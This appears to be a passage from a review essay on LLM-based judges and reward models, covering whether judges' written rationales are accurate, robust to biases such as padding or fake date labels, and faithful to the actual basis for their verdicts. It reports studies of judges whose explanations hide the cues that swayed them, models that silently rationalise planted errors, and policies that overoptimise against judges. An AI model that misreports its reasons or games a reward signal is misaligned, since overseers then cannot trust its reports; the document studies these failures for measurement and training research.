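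Most of the inconsistent rationales were vague and did not openly contradict the verdict. One praised "the answer" for its clear calculation without saying which answer it meant. Con-J's verdicts were right only 59.9% of the time when GPT-4o gave the rationale a low consistency score, compared with 85.0% overall. A vague rationale is a useful warning that the verdict is less reliable, whereas a scalar model gives only a score, with no rationale to check.

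Ye and colleagues also gave Con-J's rationales to the untrained model, which then judged more accurately. They take this as a sign that the rationales are useful. But a rationale usually reveals which answer Con-J preferred, so the untrained model could have copied the verdict without following the reasoning.

A pilot experiment suggests that checking the rationales in the training data would make judges more accurate. Ye and colleagues trained one judge on 3,181 examples whose rationales GPT-4o had given full marks, and another on the same number with lower marks. The first reached 67.6% accuracy and the second 64.3%. Good rationales may be more common for easier or more clearly labelled problems, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rationales.

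### Later judges that reason at length

Later judges write much more before deciding. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) instructs the judge to solve a mathematics or coding problem itself before evaluating the answers. For the soldiers problem, it would have to work out the answer, 475 metres, itself. For other requests, the judge first writes a weighted list of criteria. In reinforcement learning, it then receives +1 if its verdict matches the label and −1 if it doesn't, so the reward still depends only on the verdict.

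However, the main version of RM-R1 learns from more than labels. Before reinforcement learning, it is trained to imitate about 8,700 explanations that stronger models, such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote to justify the labelled choice. Training without this stage raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 85.8% to 89.5%. Adding better instructions and the explanations raised it to 91.4%, so labels alone accounted for most of the gain on that test.

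Chen and colleagues also compared a judge trained to reason with one trained to give only its answer, using the same preference data. The reasoning judge averaged 81.2% across three benchmarks and the answer-only judge 77.4%. Their scores were almost the same on RewardBench, but the reasoning judge scored 7.1 points higher on RMB and 3.7 points higher on RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to subtle errors and resistance to style. The RM-Bench gain may partly reflect greater robustness, but the average score doesn't separate that from better problem-solving. The training methods also differed, with the answer-only judge learning by imitation and the reasoning judge by reinforcement learning.

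The RM-R1 paper's evidence for interpretability is a case study of two answers about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. The judge trained without borrowed explanations preferred a long, tidy list. RM-R1 put accuracy first and chose the other answer, partly because the list included "vision loss", which it called untypical. Putting accuracy first is a more sensible way to judge a medical answer, but sickle-cell disease can damage eyesight, so part of RM-R1's rationale is doubtful. Wang and colleagues found a similar weakness in code, where training on verdicts alone didn't teach a judge to assess correctness reliably.

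Judges may have to get their ability to reason from something other than preference training. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports failing to train a generative judge from an ordinary 70-billion-parameter instruction-following model and switching to a related model already trained to reason. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) did teach judges to reason, with a simple rule-based reward and no example explanations. It reports higher accuracy, but that alone doesn't establish robustness.

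### Does reasoning make these judges harder to sway?

The cleanest later comparison uses one model, Qwen 3 4B, with its reasoning mode on and off. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that padding the answers reduced the consistency of the model's judgements to 73.9% without reasoning and 83.5% with it. Reasoning also helped against every other bias in the study. This supports the idea that working through a comparison makes a judge less easily distracted. But consistent judgements can still be wrong, and the researchers prompted an existing model without training it on preference labels.

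A wider comparison gives a less favourable picture. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, tested 18 judges on twelve biases, such as padding the worse answer, adding citations to it, or telling the judge that most people prefer it. They measured the share of originally correct verdicts that became wrong. Three of the biases don't apply to scalar models, so the last column averages the other nine, weighted by the size of each test set:

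| Judge | Twelve biases | Nine shared biases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 10.2% | 8.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 11.8% | 12.0% |
| o4-mini, reasoning | 12.3% | 14.1% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 12.4% | 9.1% |
| Two Skywork-Reward-V2 scalar models | not applicable | 11.4% each |
| Five other scalar models | not applicable | 20.6–26.6% |
| Four generative judges fine-tuned for judging | 23.9–42.4% | 27.6–51.8% |

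Zhou and colleagues conclude that strong reasoning helps generative judges resist bias, but their results suggest that it isn't necessary. Kimi-K2-Instruct, which they don't class as a reasoning model, did better on the shared biases than two of the three reasoning models. So did the two 8-billion-parameter Skywork scalar models, which write no reasons. Padding changed 30.5% of o4-mini's correct verdicts, compared with 12.5% and 15.5% for the Skywork models.

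Zhou and colleagues attribute the Skywork models' robustness to larger and cleaner preference datasets. Another scalar model of about the same size matched one of the Skywork models in accuracy on unaltered answers (83.1% against 83.0%), but changed its correct verdicts twice as often when the answers were altered. Better preference data can apparently make a judge more robust without written reasons, which counts against the view that legibility and robustness must share a cause.

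The generative judges fine-tuned for judging did worst of all. This does not necessarily refute Con-J, because the judges in the table used different base models, data and training methods, and some of the fine-tuned ones were much older than the reasoning models. Con-J's bias experiment, by contrast, compared two judges that learned from the same labels. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor *RM-R1* repeats that experiment.

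Training a policy against a judge is a harder test of the judge than fixed edits. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained policies against judges with and without reasoning, then scored the policies with a separate "gold-standard" judge. Policies trained against judges without reasoning showed the familiar overoptimisation. The study reports substantially different results for policies trained against reasoning judges. However, the gold standard is also an AI judge, so a policy that learned to fool both judges would seem to have succeeded.

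## Supervising a judge's reasons as well as its verdicts

Con-J and RM-R1 learned mainly from whether their verdicts matched the labels. In 2026, two groups made the reward also depend on how good the judge's reasons are. Wang and colleagues compare the reasons with those of human experts, while *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares them with a reference explanation written by a stronger model.

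### From comments to a checklist

Wang and colleagues start from HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which experts compare two answers and explain their preference in their own words. They took 1,000 pairs from coding, science, general conversation and multilingual tasks, and had GPT-5 break the comments on each pair into atomic reasons, each a single specific criticism that a reader can check against the answers. GPT-5 left out vague praise, repetition and points on which the experts contradicted each other. Each resulting checklist has three to seven reasons.

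In one pair, a user claims that "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. Answer A says that Geoffrey Howe may have called himself "mesmerized" by her, and explains the difference between metaphors and literal claims. Answer B says that no sources support the story. The experts preferred B. In their checklist, they criticised A for giving no source for the "mesmerized" remark, never directly rejecting the user's claim, and including an irrelevant discussion of metaphors.

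The judge lists its own reasons, most important first, and then gives a verdict. Another language model scores how well the judge's list covers each human reason, from 0 for missing, contradicted or hopelessly vague to 1 for a full match. Each of the judge's reasons can count towards only one human reason. Otherwise, a broad complaint such as "A is inaccurate and unhelpful" might match the whole checklist. Rationale consistency is the average share of the human reasons that the judge recovers:

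RC = (1/N) Σ_k S_k / H_k

Here N is the number of pairs, H_k is the number of human reasons for pair k, and S_k is the total score under the best one-to-one matching. On the Thatcher question, GPT-5 recovered all three reasons and scored 100%. DeepSeek-R1 praised the explanation of metaphors, chose A and scored 0%. On another pair, Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the story that the experts preferred but scored only 8.3%, because it got 0.25 for one of their three reasons and nothing for the other two.

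During testing, judges could list only five reasons, so they couldn't raise their scores by mentioning everything. The best of the 19 models that Wang and colleagues tested recovered about 40% of the experts' reasons. That result is hard to judge without knowing how many of one expert's reasons a second expert would recover. The choice of model for matching the judges' reasons to the experts' seems to matter little, since two very different models gave almost identical scores.

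### Multiplying the two rewards

For training, Wang and colleagues score the reasons by average precision, which also takes their order into account:

R_reasons = (1/H) Σ_k P(k) · hit(k)

In this formula, hit(k) is 1 if the judge's k-th reason matches a human one and 0 otherwise, and P(k) is the share of its first k reasons that match. Suppose the experts gave four reasons and the judge gives five, of which two match. If the matches come first and third, the score is (1 + 2/3) / 4, or 0.42. If they come third and fifth, it is (1/3 + 2/5) / 4, or 0.18. The judge recovers half the experts' reasons in both cases, but it scores higher when it lists them earlier.

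The full reward is R_reasons × R_verdict, where R_verdict is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The judge therefore gets no reward if its verdict is wrong or if none of its reasons match.

When Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding only the reasons, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted them. So a judge can learn to write the reasons an expert would give without basing its verdict on them. Multiplying the reward for reasons by the reward for verdicts means the judge gets nothing unless it earns both, but it could still learn them as two separate skills.

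The combined reward had a clear effect on rationale consistency:

| Judge | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.1% | 23.9% |
| Trained on verdicts only | 21.1% | 16.8% |
| Trained on the combined reward | 37.2% | 25.3% |

During training, both judges became about equally good at picking the right answer, but the judge trained on verdicts alone gave increasingly empty reasons. The share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0%. With the combined reward, that share fell to 0.05%, and almost all the reasons cited specific evidence in the answers. A language model classified the reasons, but the change is too large for a few misclassifications to explain. The combined reward should also make the judge more legible, since a reader can check a claim that an advert exceeds 100 characters much more easily than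 a claim that it is "more engaging".

The creative-writing result is much weaker. Different annotators wrote those checklists, and the combined reward raised consistency by only 1.4 points over the untrained judge. With 207 test cases, a gain that small could be chance. Training on HelpSteer3's reasons seems to have kept the judge's consistency on creative writing from falling, without teaching it much about how people evaluate such writing.

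Adding the reward for reasons also made the verdicts more accurate. The larger of the two trained judges improved from 84.9% to 87.1% on RM-Bench and from 75.7% to 82.0% on JudgeBench, a set of difficult reasoning and knowledge problems. The smaller judge gained 3.1 points on RM-Bench and 9.1 on JudgeBench.

Wang and colleagues then trained policies against the larger judge. On the creative-writing part of the Arena Hard v2 benchmark, the policy scored 62.0% when the judge had learned from verdicts alone and 69.1% when the judge had learned from the combined reward. On the hard prompts, the scores were 19.1% and 21.2%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

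They call a correct verdict with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", which is an unfortunate term because in AI safety it usually means that a model behaves well during training to avoid being changed, while pursuing some other goal. Nothing in these experiments suggests that the judges are doing this. When o3-mini accepted an advert's claim to be under 100 characters without counting them, it was taking a shortcut.

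### Right for the wrong reasons

Lai and colleagues use a better name for the same problem, spurious correctness. They define it as the share of a judge's correct verdicts whose rationale misses the reference reasons. Their fidelity score is the share of all verdicts that are correct and have a matching rationale. Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts, of which 75 are correct, and 30 of those 75 rest on the wrong reasons. Its spurious correctness is 30/75, or 40%, and its fidelity score is 45/100, or 45%. In general,

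fidelity score = accuracy × (1 − spurious correctness)

To grade a rationale, a language model picks out the decisive points in the reference explanation and checks whether the judge identified them. If the decisive point is a calculation error and the judge criticizes the answer's tone instead, the rationale fails.

Lai and colleagues compared two judges with almost the same accuracy. One was Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose model. The other, RRM-32B from *Reward Reasoning Model*, had learned to judge through reinforcement learning.

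| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Spurious, Qwen3-14B | Spurious, RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

They then used each judge to train the same small policy, Qwen3-8B. For every prompt, the judge compared the policy's answer with a fixed answer from another model. The policy received +1 if its answer won and −1 if it didn't, with a penalty for overlong answers. The reward rose steadily under both judges. On separate tests, the policy trained against Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained against RRM-32B got much worse.

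This is good evidence that a developer can't tell from accuracy alone whether a judge is safe to optimise against. It is weaker evidence that bad reasons caused the collapse, because the judges also differ in size, base model and training. RRM-32B might have learned to favour some feature of answers that the policy could exploit, and its poor rationales could be a result of that or unrelated to it.

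Lai and colleagues also computed correlations across a larger group of judges. Depending on the benchmark, a judge's fidelity score correlated with the performance of the policy trained against it at 0.92 to 0.96, while its accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38. But the group was small, and most of the judges were versions of the same two Qwen3 models. One judge, RRM-32B, also accounts for much of accuracy's low correlation. When we recompute the correlations from the published scores of the other six judges, fidelity is still the better predictor, but by a smaller margin. On HelpSteer3, the correlation is 0.90 for fidelity and 0.81 for accuracy. On the other two benchmarks, it is 0.81 and 0.92 for fidelity and about 0.65 for accuracy.

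### Rewarding verdicts only when the reasons match

In R-Align, the judge receives a reward of 1 only if its verdict is correct and its rationale matches the reference, and 0 otherwise. Lai and colleagues trained judges with this reward and others with a reward for correct verdicts alone. The last column gives the average score of a policy trained against each judge, which started at 53.9:

| Judge | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | Spurious correctness | Fidelity score | Policy's average |
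|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained | 72.9% | 45.8% | 39.5% | 58.1 |
| 8B, verdicts only | 72.9% | 44.6% | 40.4% | 57.6 |
| 8B, R-Align | 73.1% | 34.6% | 47.8% | 59.7 |
| 14B, untrained | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% | 59.1 |
| 14B, verdicts only | 75.5% | 46.9% | 40.1% | 59.4 |
| 14B, R-Align | 76.3% | 29.2% | 54.0% | 61.7 |

These comparisons are more informative than the one with RRM-32B because the judges of each size share a base model and preference labels. Training the 8B judge on verdicts alone raised its accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 82.7% to 89.2%, yet the policy trained against it was slightly worse than the one trained against the untrained judge. R-Align produced the best policy at both sizes, by about two points on average.

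The gains were uneven, however. With the 8B judges, R-Align's policy did better than the verdict-only policy on WildBench, a set of real user requests (89.2 against 84.3), and lost less ability in competition mathematics. But it did worse on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, scoring 26.9 compared with 30.3 for the verdict-only policy and 32.0 for the model before any of this training.

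R-Align's judges also had help from a much stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference explanations. A judge rewarded for matching these explanations may learn from them some of what makes an answer good, so part of the improvement could come from that information rather than from having to give good reasons. A fairer comparison would give the verdict-only judge information from Gemini in another form, such as Gemini's confidence in each label.

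### Who wrote the reference reasons?

RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference have labels but no human comments, so Lai and colleagues showed Gemini 3 Pro the preferred answer and asked it to explain why that answer was better. If there was no important difference, Gemini was told to explain how tone, brevity or formatting justified the label. Gemini was therefore defending someone else's decision, much as Con-J did when given a hint. If a labeller had picked an answer because it looked longer, Gemini could give a more respectable reason, and R-Align would reward the judge for giving that reason too. For HelpSteer3, Gemini instead summarised the comments of three experts.

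Gemini 3 Pro, which also graded the rationales in the benchmark, had the lowest spurious correctness of any model on all three datasets. On PPE-Preference, its verdicts were correct only 62.7% of the time, less often than Qwen3-14B's, but only 1.6% of those correct verdicts had reasons that failed the test. This low figure is unsurprising, because the model was compared with explanations it wrote itself.

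Human annotators checked Gemini's grading on 53 cases and agreed well with it (F1 = 0.90). But the rationales they checked came from Qwen3-14B, and they compared these with the reference explanations without assessing whether those explanations were right. So the check didn't test whether Gemini graded its own rationales too generously, or whether its reference explanations gave the real reasons for people's choices.

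Gemini's agreement with itself can't fully explain its results, because other strong models also did well. GPT-5 in its reasoning mode had spurious correctness of 11.7% on HelpSteer3 and 6.9% on PPE-Preference. Lai and colleagues take such results as a sign that the reasons behind good preference data are fairly objective. That is plausible, although frontier models may also share ways of explaining their choices that people don't use.

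The two papers' results on HelpSteer3 make this more puzzling. About 94% of Gemini 3 Pro's correct verdicts passed the test in *R-Align*. In Wang and colleagues' test, even the strongest models, including Gemini 3 Pro, recovered only about 40% of the experts' separate criticisms. The tests measure different things. Naming the main reason for a preference is easier than finding four or five specific faults, and a summary written by Gemini is probably easier for Gemini to match. A score for a judge's reasons means little unless we know who wrote the reference and how much of it the judge had to match.

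The two scores also don't measure faithfulness. A judge could choose an answer because it is longer and then write the reason an expert would have given. It would receive the full reward on both scores whenever the longer answer happened to be the right one.

### Using critiques as rewards

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* gives a correct verdict a reward of 1, plus a bonus if the main arguments in the judge's critique are similar enough to those in a human critique. This is less strict than R-Align, because a lucky guess with a bad critique still gets 1.

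The work has some of the clearest evidence that human reasons are useful here. On 49 critiques that humans had labelled for soundness, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time on its own, and 92% of the time when it compared the critique's main points with a human's. For the cheaper GPT-5 mini, accuracy rose from 49% to 86%. These are large differences, though the sample is small. Apparently, a weak model that can't judge whether a critique is sound can still often recognize whether two critiques make the same point.

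The bonus raised a small judge's average accuracy across seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper reports 64.8%, but its seven listed scores average 63.4%.) Giving the bonus even when the verdict was wrong lowered the average to 62.8%, and the critiques stopped improving later in training. The bonus had a larger effect on policies trained against the judge. In comparisons graded by four language models, answers from the policy trained against the critique-based judge won 52% of the time, compared with 39% for the policy trained against the verdict-only judge. The winning policy's answers were also shorter.

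Most preference datasets have no critiques. Giving the bonus where critiques existed and rewarding only the verdict elsewhere worked worse than giving no bonus, perhaps because the two kinds of data then had conflicting rewards. The solution was to train another model to predict the bonus for data without critiques, and to keep updating that model as the judge's writing changed.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, go further by training a model to write a checklist for any pair of answers. It learns from 12,000 pairs with human critiques and then writes checklists for 48,000 pairs that have only labels. A second component marks each point on the checklist as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's critique, and the score is

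2m / (2m + u + 2e)

where m, u and e are the numbers of matched, missing and incorrect points. With two matched, one missing and one incorrect, the score is 4/7, or 0.57. Getting a point wrong costs more than leaving it out. If every attempt at a pair leads to the wrong verdict, the judge sees which points it missed and tries again, without being told which answer people preferred.

Across seven benchmarks, EnGRICH raised one base model's average accuracy to 69.2%, from 65.9% with verdict-only training, and another's to 70.3%, from 67.4%. When Li and colleagues trained the second model without the reward for covering the checklist, the share of its correct verdicts that came with unreliable critiques rose from 17.1% to 25.8%.

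They also tested a reward for rationale consistency, and it did no better than verdict-only training. With the first base model, both kinds of judge averaged 65.9%. With the second, the rationale-consistency judges averaged 66.6% and the verdict-only judges 67.4%. But the rationale-consistency judges could learn only from the 12,000 pairs with critiques, while the verdict-only judges had all 60,000. Nearly matching them with a fifth of the data is respectable, so this is not clearly a failure to replicate the benefit. Still, for a developer who has far more labels than critiques, rewarding reasons only where critiques exist may not be worth it.

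*Judging the Justification* (2026) assesses, without reference explanations, whether a rationale is valid and supports the verdict. When several judgements reach the same correct verdict, it trains the judge to favour the better-justified ones, whereas Con-J's training treated them all alike. The paper reports better verdicts and rationales than strong baselines produced. But the method needs an evaluator that can recognise a valid rationale unaided, and GPT-5 mini couldn't do this on the 49 critiques. For image generation, *RationalRewards* (2026) uses a simpler filter, keeping a machine-written rationale only if a teacher model can recover the correct preference from it. A false rationale that points clearly to the right image could still pass.

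### Adding reasons to preference pairs

Reasons can also go directly into the data for training a policy, without a separate judge. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, add a machine-written explanation r to each preference pair. Their loss is

loss = DPO loss − γ log π(r | prompt, chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

The policy learns to favour the chosen answer and also to explain why someone would prefer it, with γ setting how much the explanation counts. In most of the experiments, the same 7-billion-parameter model wrote the explanations and then learned from them.

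On one dataset, ordinary DPO needed about 9,000 pairs to win 60% of comparisons with the starting model, while the version with explanations needed about 3,000. GPT-4o judged these comparisons. The content of the explanations mattered. When Just and colleagues shuffled them so that each went with the wrong pair, the resulting policy won fewer than 1% of comparisons against one trained on the original explanations. A policy trained on explanations that meant the opposite of the originals won 10%.

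These results suggest that an explanation can supply some of what a preference label leaves out. But a model's guess at the reason may be wrong. On the first dataset, the average length of the policy's answers fell from 2,021 with ordinary DPO to 364 with explanations, and Just and colleagues observe that answers became much shorter when the explanations mentioned conciseness. If the labellers had cared about accuracy instead, the policy would still have learned to be brief. The explanation also comes after the preference in the loss, so the policy learns to justify a choice it has been given, and nothing in the formula makes that choice depend on the explanation.

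### The cost of human reasons, and disagreement about them

Human reasons would avoid some of this guesswork, but they are expensive. Wang and colleagues argue that collecting them adds little work, because good annotation projects already ask for reasons to make people read more carefully, so annotators only need to organise their comments into specific points. This may be true for HelpSteer3's experts, but it is less likely for ordinary crowdworkers. In Wu's study, about a third of crowdworkers' justifications were too vague to trace to either response. Comparing critiques also takes computing time. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, the full method made each training step 26% longer for a small judge and 17% longer for a larger one.

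Disagreement among annotators is a harder problem than cost. For the creative-writing test, Wang and colleagues started with 350 cases, each with three annotators, and discarded the roughly 41% on which the annotators disagreed, leaving 207. Lai and colleagues told Gemini to follow the majority of experts, and to put objective errors ahead of matters of taste when the experts disagreed. This makes sense for a bug in a program, but two readers may well prefer the same film review for different and equally good reasons, and a single reference can't represent both sets of reasons.

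A checklist can also leave out a good reason. One of the experts on the Thatcher question remarked that Hurd's first name was actually Douglas, and GPT-5 dropped the remark from the checklist as extraneous. When GPT-5 later judged the question, the second reason on its list was that Answer A had turned to Geoffrey Howe without mentioning Douglas Hurd. Hurd was a minister under Thatcher, so this is a fair criticism. The extra reason didn't affect GPT-5's rationale consistency, because that measure ignores reasons that aren't on the checklist. But average precision would have fallen from 1 to (1 + 2/3 + 3/4) / 3, or 0.81. A judge trained on average precision would learn to leave the point out, or at least to put it last.

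One remedy would be to keep each annotator's reasons as a separate list and score the judge against the list it matches best. The judge could then earn full credit for giving any one annotator's good reasons, without having to guess the consensus. But it would also have more chances to match a list by luck, so the developer would need to check that a judge can't score well while ignoring the answers.

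## Testing whether stated reasons produce the verdict

A judge can give the reasons an expert would give and still decide on other grounds, such as length. Pan and colleagues point out that a reward model given only the generated text can't distinguish this judge from one that decides for the reasons it states. *Judging the Justification* checks whether a rationale supports its verdict, but a rationale made up to excuse the verdict would support it too. To find out whether the reasons had any effect, an experimenter has to change something and see what else changes.

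### Swapping the labels

The simplest experiment adds a cue, a detail that shouldn't affect the verdict. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) showed six judges 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of creative writing. They put a made-up label on each text, such as a date of 1950 or 2025, and then swapped the labels. The verdict shift below is the change in how often the judge picked the first text after the swap.

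| Judge, texts and label | Verdict shift | Rationales that mention the label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, factual answers, date | 30 points | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, creative writing, date | 71 points | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B, factual answers, date | 32 points | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B, creative writing, author's education | 74 points | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B, factual answers, author's ethnicity | 3 points | 46% |

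*The Silent Judge* (2025), which used the same two measures, found that the justifications never mentioned the labels at all.

Some of these shifts are defensible, since a judge has no way to detect that the dates are invented, and a factual answer from 1950 may well be out of date. But when a judge favors the newer answer for this reason, its explanation should give that reason, and GPT-4o's explanations never did.

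The prompt also asked for the choice first and the reason second. These models write from left to right, so the written reason came too late to affect the choice. The experiment therefore tests explanations given after the fact. A judge that reasons before deciding might do better.

The ethnicity result is the reverse. Qwen3 often mentioned the label, but its verdicts hardly changed overall. This doesn't quite prove that it ignored the label, because the measure is of net change, so 20 verdicts moving in each direction would cancel out.

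### Cue invariance

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, turn this kind of experiment into a formal requirement. A judge is cue-invariant if, with the texts X held fixed, changing the cue C affects neither its ranking r nor its explanation e:

Pr(r | X, C) = Pr(r | X)

E[φ(e) | X, C] = E[φ(e) | X]

Here φ is any measurable property of the explanation, such as how closely its wording fits the label. If a judge breaks the first condition, its verdict is anchored to the cue, and if it breaks the second, its rationale is anchored to the cue.

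They tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In most of the tests, the judge compared two paraphrased summaries by the same language model, so there was little to choose between them. Two people who checked 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. The judge saw the summaries in one of five conditions:

- no labels
- labels attributing summary 1 to a language model and summary 2 to a traditional program
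- the same labels reversed
- meaningless badges
- reversed labels that the experimenters then corrected

The judges also followed three procedures. In the first, they gave a verdict and a short explanation. In the second, they considered accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. In the third, called Proof-Before-Preference, they wrote notes with quotations, which the program then locked, and had to score the summaries from those notes alone. Each cell gives the result without labels and then with the first set of labels:

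| Judge | Direct verdict: chose summary 1 | By criteria: ties | Locked notes: ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 54.0%, 100% | 84.0%, 21.5% | 93.7%, 92.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.0%, 86.0% | 80.4%, 19.8% | 92.4%, 92.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 55.0%, 100% | 71.0%, 7.6% | 82.4%, 82.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.0%, 75.0% | 72.8%, 10.3% | 88.5%, 87.2% |
| Zephyr-7B | 51.0%, 100% | 73.5%, 12.8% | 89.7%, 89.5% |

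Judges using the criteria recognised most of the ties until the labels appeared. Locking the notes kept the verdicts stable, but a judge that nearly always declares a tie will give stable verdicts anyway. The procedure still needs to be tested in the same way on pairs with a real winner.

The labels clearly affected the verdicts, but these results don't show that the judges were responding to what the labels meant. If the judges preferred text by language models, reversing the labels should have reversed their choices. But one table shows Gemma still choosing summary 1 by 800 to 200, while another shows it moving towards summary 2. The paper also gives no confidence intervals.

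Reversing the labels also changed the explanations. When the verdict stayed the same, about 43% of Mistral's explanations still leaned towards the label's wording, compared with at most 10% for Gemma, Qwen and Zephyr. The paper also reports that explanations drifted by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is hard to believe. It defines drift as (1 − cosine similarity)/2, so two explanations of the same verdict would have a cosine similarity of −0.5 or lower.

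The most useful result for legibility comes from padding one summary with redundant text. The share of explanations that echoed this cue, for example by praising the extra words as detail, was 30–55% for direct verdicts, 48–70% for judgements by criteria and 15–26% with locked notes. Judging by criteria made the judges easier to sway despite looking more orderly, perhaps because "completeness" let them justify rewarding padding.

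### Why invariance is only a proxy

Tapwal and colleagues call cue invariance "necessary (but not sufficient)" for reliable explanations. For example, a judge that always picked the longer answer and wrote "this answer is more accurate" would misreport its reasons every time. It would still pass the test, because swapping the authors' names would change neither its verdict nor its explanation.

A judge can also be faithful without being invariant. If its verdict favors the newer answer and its explanation cites the date, both will change when the dates are swapped, as they should. Cue invariance therefore measures robustness to one cue rather than faithfulness. When a judge fails the test, its explanation can be checked for whether it acknowledges the cue's influence.

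A cue test also covers only the influences that somebody thought to plant. *RewardExplainer* (2026) starts from the stated reason instead. If the stated reason is that the winning answer cites sources, the test removes the citations from that answer, adds some to the losing one, and has the same reward model score both again. If the reason is real, the first score should fall and the second should rise. This can expose an invented reason, but removing citations also shortens the answer, and the reward model may be responding to the change in length.

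### Forcing the verdict and replacing the reasons

*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (Devasier, 2026) describes two interventions on LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, as it judged whether evidence supported or refuted 500 real-world claims. The model can fill in the words of a text in any order, so an experimenter can fix either the verdict or the justification and let the model write the other.

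When a wrong verdict was fixed in place, LLaDA's justification contradicted it in 44% of cases and rationalised it in the other 56%. It used faulty logic in 37% of all cases and invented facts in 13%. Devasier then gave the model these justifications, with words such as "true" and "false" hidden, and let it choose the verdict. One justification invented a September date for Amy Coney Barrett joining the Supreme Court, and the model rejected the claim that she joined on 26 October 2020.

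LLaDA's accuracy was 57.3% with these justifications, 86.2% when it worked normally, and 97.1% with justifications written by people. If the second test used all the justifications from the first, a model that always followed them would have been right about 44% of the time, and one that ignored them about 86%. LLaDA's 57.3% is closer to the result for always following them.

Yet when LLaDA ran normally, it reached a verdict in the first few steps, before it had written most of the justification. Delaying the verdict until 90% of the justification was written lowered accuracy to 71.9%. So replacing the reasons can show that they can change a verdict, but not that they produced the original one. This result comes from one model of an unusual type on one task, but the same caution applies to any replacement test.

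### RFEval

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, use replaced reasoning on a much larger scale, with 7,186 problems and twelve open reasoning models. The models are solving problems, not judging pairs of answers, though one task is to decide whether a conference should accept a paper. Each model first answers normally. It then gets the same problem again, but its chain of thought already begins with a plausible, flawed argument for a wrong answer, and it has to continue from there. To count as faithful, the model must meet two conditions:

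- Stance consistency: in both runs, the reasoning, any explanation and the final answer support the same option, or a later part says what was wrong with an earlier part.
- Causal influence: the planted argument changes either the option that the model's new reasoning supports or its final answer.

Suppose the planted argument for the soldiers problem contains the error 2000 − 1050 = 1400, which leads to 700 metres a day. A model that continues from the error to 700 is wrong but faithful. A model that answers 475 without mentioning the error has made a silent correction, which fails the consistency condition. A model that points out that the subtraction should give 950 and then answers 475 is consistent, but under the published definition it shows no causal influence, because its reasoning and answer are the same as they were without the planted argument. RFEval therefore counts it as unfaithful,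 although we would want a robust reasoner to respond this way.

Han and colleagues report that most failures came from inconsistency after the planted argument, so this flaw in the definition probably doesn't drive the results. They count only the cases where the planted argument opposed the model's own reasoning, about 73% of the total. Of these, 50.3% were faithful:

| Range | Models |
|---|---|
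| 60–75% | Qwen3-32B (73.3%), Llama-Nemotron-Super (68.5%), R1-Qwen-32B (64.2%), R1-Qwen-7B (61.4%) |
| 45–60% | MiMo-RL-Zero (58.7%), R1-Llama-8B (58.5%), R1-Llama-70B (56.5%), MiMo-RL (46.3%) |
| 25–45% | Qwen3-8B (42.0%), gpt-oss-20b (32.1%), gpt-oss-120b (27.5%), Magistral-Small (26.1%) |

Larger models were not reliably more faithful. Faithfulness averaged 24.2% for code, 28.1% for mathematics and 70.2% for legal questions. Han and colleagues suggest that a model has to correct a planted error to finish a calculation, and often does so without writing out the correction, whereas a legal argument can proceed in several ways.

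Accuracy was a poor predictor of faithfulness. After controlling for differences between models and tasks, the correlation between the two was 0.09, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

They also compared versions of the same model after different kinds of training:

| Training | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.3% | 65.9% |
| Imitating examples | 60.1% | 61.4% |
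| Reinforcement learning only | 58.7% | not tested |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 46.3% | 50.9% |

Adding reinforcement learning after imitation lowered the score by 14 points in one model family and 10 in the other. Reinforcement learning alone barely changed MiMo's score, so the drop may depend on how developers combine the two methods. Part of the drop could be a good sign if the trained models openly rejected the planted argument more often.

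This reinforcement learning mostly rewarded correct answers and the right format, so we can't infer from the result what human preference labels would do. But a judge trained only on its verdicts has a similar problem, because its reward also doesn't depend on whether the reasoning led to the answer. When Han and colleagues applied a publicly available reward for step-by-step reasoning to four R1 models, inconsistent outputs scored slightly higher on average than consistent ones (0.67 against 0.63).

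### What a judge's activations contain

In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested 50 open judges on a set in which the worse answer looks better on the surface. After averaging over both orders of the answers, the judges' verdicts agreed with the human labels only 45.6% of the time. A probe trained on the same judges' internal activations agreed with those labels 84.6% of the time.

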